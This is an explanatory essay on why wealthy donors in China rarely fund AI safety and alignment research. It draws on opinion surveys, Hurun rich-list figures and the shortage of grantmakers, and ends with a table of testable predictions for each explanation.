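Surveys show far more enthusiasm for AI in China than in the United States. The first three rows below come from Qian's *Boarding China's Last Bus* (2026), which cites Stanford's AI Index and a study by the University of Queensland and KPMG. The last two are Ipsos and Edelman results from Actualno's *Защо Китай не се притеснява от AI апокалипсис*, which summarizes a CNN report.

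| Respondents who | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| See AI as more beneficial than harmful | Over 85% | Under 45% |
| Are willing to trust AI output at work | 73% | 52% |
| Use AI intentionally | 88% | 48% |
| Find AI products exciting | 83% | 33% |
| Trust their government to do what is right | 86% | 39% |

None of these questions is about catastrophe, and a person can enjoy using a chatbot and still worry about what a much more capable system might do. Qian also argues that fear of AI can look like enthusiasm, because people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s learned to treat adaptation as the only permissible response to upheaval.

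The question about government may be the most relevant, because someone who trusts the state to contain a dangerous AI system will see less need for private research. Some philanthropists similarly leave environmental protection to officials.

Averages are also weak evidence of what the few people who could fund a field think. The latest Hurun list has 1,176 dollar billionaires in China. If they shared the public's views, up to about 175 of them would not see AI as more beneficial than harmful.

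Culture might make people who worry about AI rarer in China, but a field needs very few donors. Liang Fang, who leads AI safety work at Concordia AI, says that Chinese thought treats humans and nature as a unity, so people see technology as a companion rather than a destroyer. Minval Politika, an Azerbaijani site, quotes her in its summary of a New York Times report. Yet she and her colleagues grew concerned enough about AI to make a career of it.

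### Donors who own AI companies

Hurun's October 2026 list of China's richest people includes 160, about one in ten, who make their money from AI, according to CBS News' *TikTok parent ByteDance's founder Zhang Yiming reclaims spot as China's richest person*. The fortune of Zhang, ByteDance's founder, rose 43% to $100 billion, almost entirely because of AI. Research on AI's dangers could lead to costly rules or frighten customers, so people who profit from AI may prefer not to pay for it.

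Donors' stakes in AI companies may not explain the absence, because Western donors such as Peter Thiel and OpenAI have had similar interests. Owning part of an AI company can even make people more likely to give, because they follow the technology closely and would suffer if an accident turned the public against it.

A financial stake may still influence which research a donor supports. About 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese base models, according to the Trivium China Podcast. A founder whose company releases open models might fund work on making AI agents follow instructions, but not a study that could justify restricting open releases.

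Interest also cannot explain the behaviour of the other 1,370 or so people on Hurun's list. They include the second and third richest people in China, Zhong Shanshan, who sells bottled water, and Robin Zeng, who makes batteries. Neither is known to fund AI safety.

### No one to advise a willing donor

A billionaire who became worried about AI would need to know which researchers were good, which legal route to use, and how to tell alignment from ordinary content moderation. No Chinese specialist grantmaker is known to offer this advice, and few independent organisations exist to receive the money. Even a willing donor might therefore give up or choose an easier cause.

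According to Lao Mein, only one group in China was doing technical alignment work in 2023, and its founder paid for everything personally. The founder had been unable to navigate Western nonprofit funding and had received nothing from effective altruists in China. Lao Mein's theory was that each side assumed the other would have made contact if money were needed. A competent grantmaker acting as an intermediary could have cleared up this misunderstanding with a phone call.

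A small team of AI risk researchers would not cost much. Lao Mein estimated salaries at $30,000 or more for competent machine-learning graduates and over $100,000 for the best, so ten researchers would cost roughly $300,000 to $1 million a year, plus computing. The higher figure is about 0.25 per cent of He Xiangjian's gift to his science fund.

However, a determined donor can manage without an existing grantmaker. Chen Tianqiao and Chrissy Luo set up their own institute, and Moskovitz and Tuna helped create the adviser they lacked. A donor could also start with the 28 groups that Concordia AI has identified.

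Donors such as Moskovitz and Tuna, however, already knew they wanted to give on a large scale. An adviser matters most for people who are mildly interested and will not spend years learning a field. Cunningham and Li report that many members of China's economic elite are looking for a "playbook" for giving and that people in China see few modern role models at home. Moskovitz and Tuna's example is of limited use to someone who has to deal with Chinese law and officials.

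#### Which came first?

In the West, a few individual patrons supported AI risk organisations before Open Philanthropy, the main grantmaker, existed. Open Philanthropy then funded more organisations, which gave later donors more choice.

China also had at least one alignment group before it had a specialist grantmaker. It apparently lacked early patrons willing to support a small, odd group without professional advice. The lack of a grantmaker is therefore unlikely to be the original reason the field is small, though it now helps to keep it small. Nobody has much reason to become a grantmaker when there are few groups to fund, and new groups struggle to find money without one.

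The anonymous effective altruism group could help break this circle, since it wants to build a community of donors in China and already has wealthy supporters. It would first have to persuade some of them that AI risk deserves their money.

### What the new AI fortunes could reveal

The explanations lead to different predictions about how newly rich people will behave. The model developers Zhipu (now Z.ai) and MiniMax are both listed in Hong Kong. Zhipu's Liu Debing and Tang Jie are worth $5.9 billion and $4.1 billion, and MiniMax's Yan Junjie is worth $3.4 billion, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng debuts in 7th place on Hurun China Rich List* (2026). If the three gave 0.1% of their combined wealth to AI safety each year, they would give $13.4 million annually. The same share of the DeepSeek founder's $41.7 billion would exceed Redwood's entire grant.

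These fortunes are held in shares, which founders cannot always sell soon after a listing. Even so, the donor population is clearly changing. Property was still the main source of donations on Hurun's 2023 list, but no mainland property developer remains among the 100 richest people in China. In the 2010s, technology donors gave more on average than donors from other industries, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Rising Tide*.

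The table starts with the explanation that has the most support.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Lack of belief | Gifts begin after prominent founders change their minds, and some come from outside the AI industry |
| No adviser and few recipients | Several donors start soon after a credible grantmaker appears |
| Company control | Founders' personal foundations give first, and companies wait for an official campaign |
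| Habit and distrust | New AI fortunes go to the founders' old universities, and independent groups get almost nothing |
| Panel selection | New science prizes still miss alignment unless the donor names it as a field |
| Financial interest | Donors outside AI give first, while AI founders fund only work that helps their products |

A serious AI accident would be a poor test of the belief explanation. Officials would probably respond to it too, so any gifts that followed might reflect either fear of AI or a wish to please the government. A gift to alignment research from a battery or drinks billionaire would be much more informative if it came in a year without such an accident or official response.

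Lack of belief comes first because it could apply to almost every potential donor and would explain why even universities have received no known gift for this research. The evidence for it is indirect and consists mostly of what founders have not said. The evidence for a lack of advisers and recipients includes a concrete case, the alignment group whose founder paid its bills, but that case rests on one participant's account.

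Company control is the explanation with the best statistical support, but it ranks third because founders can give their own money and often do. Habit and distrust mainly explain why independent groups are weak, and panels can only choose within the fields donors set. Financial interest ranks last because about nine in ten people on Hurun's list made their fortunes outside AI, and none of them is known to fund the research either.
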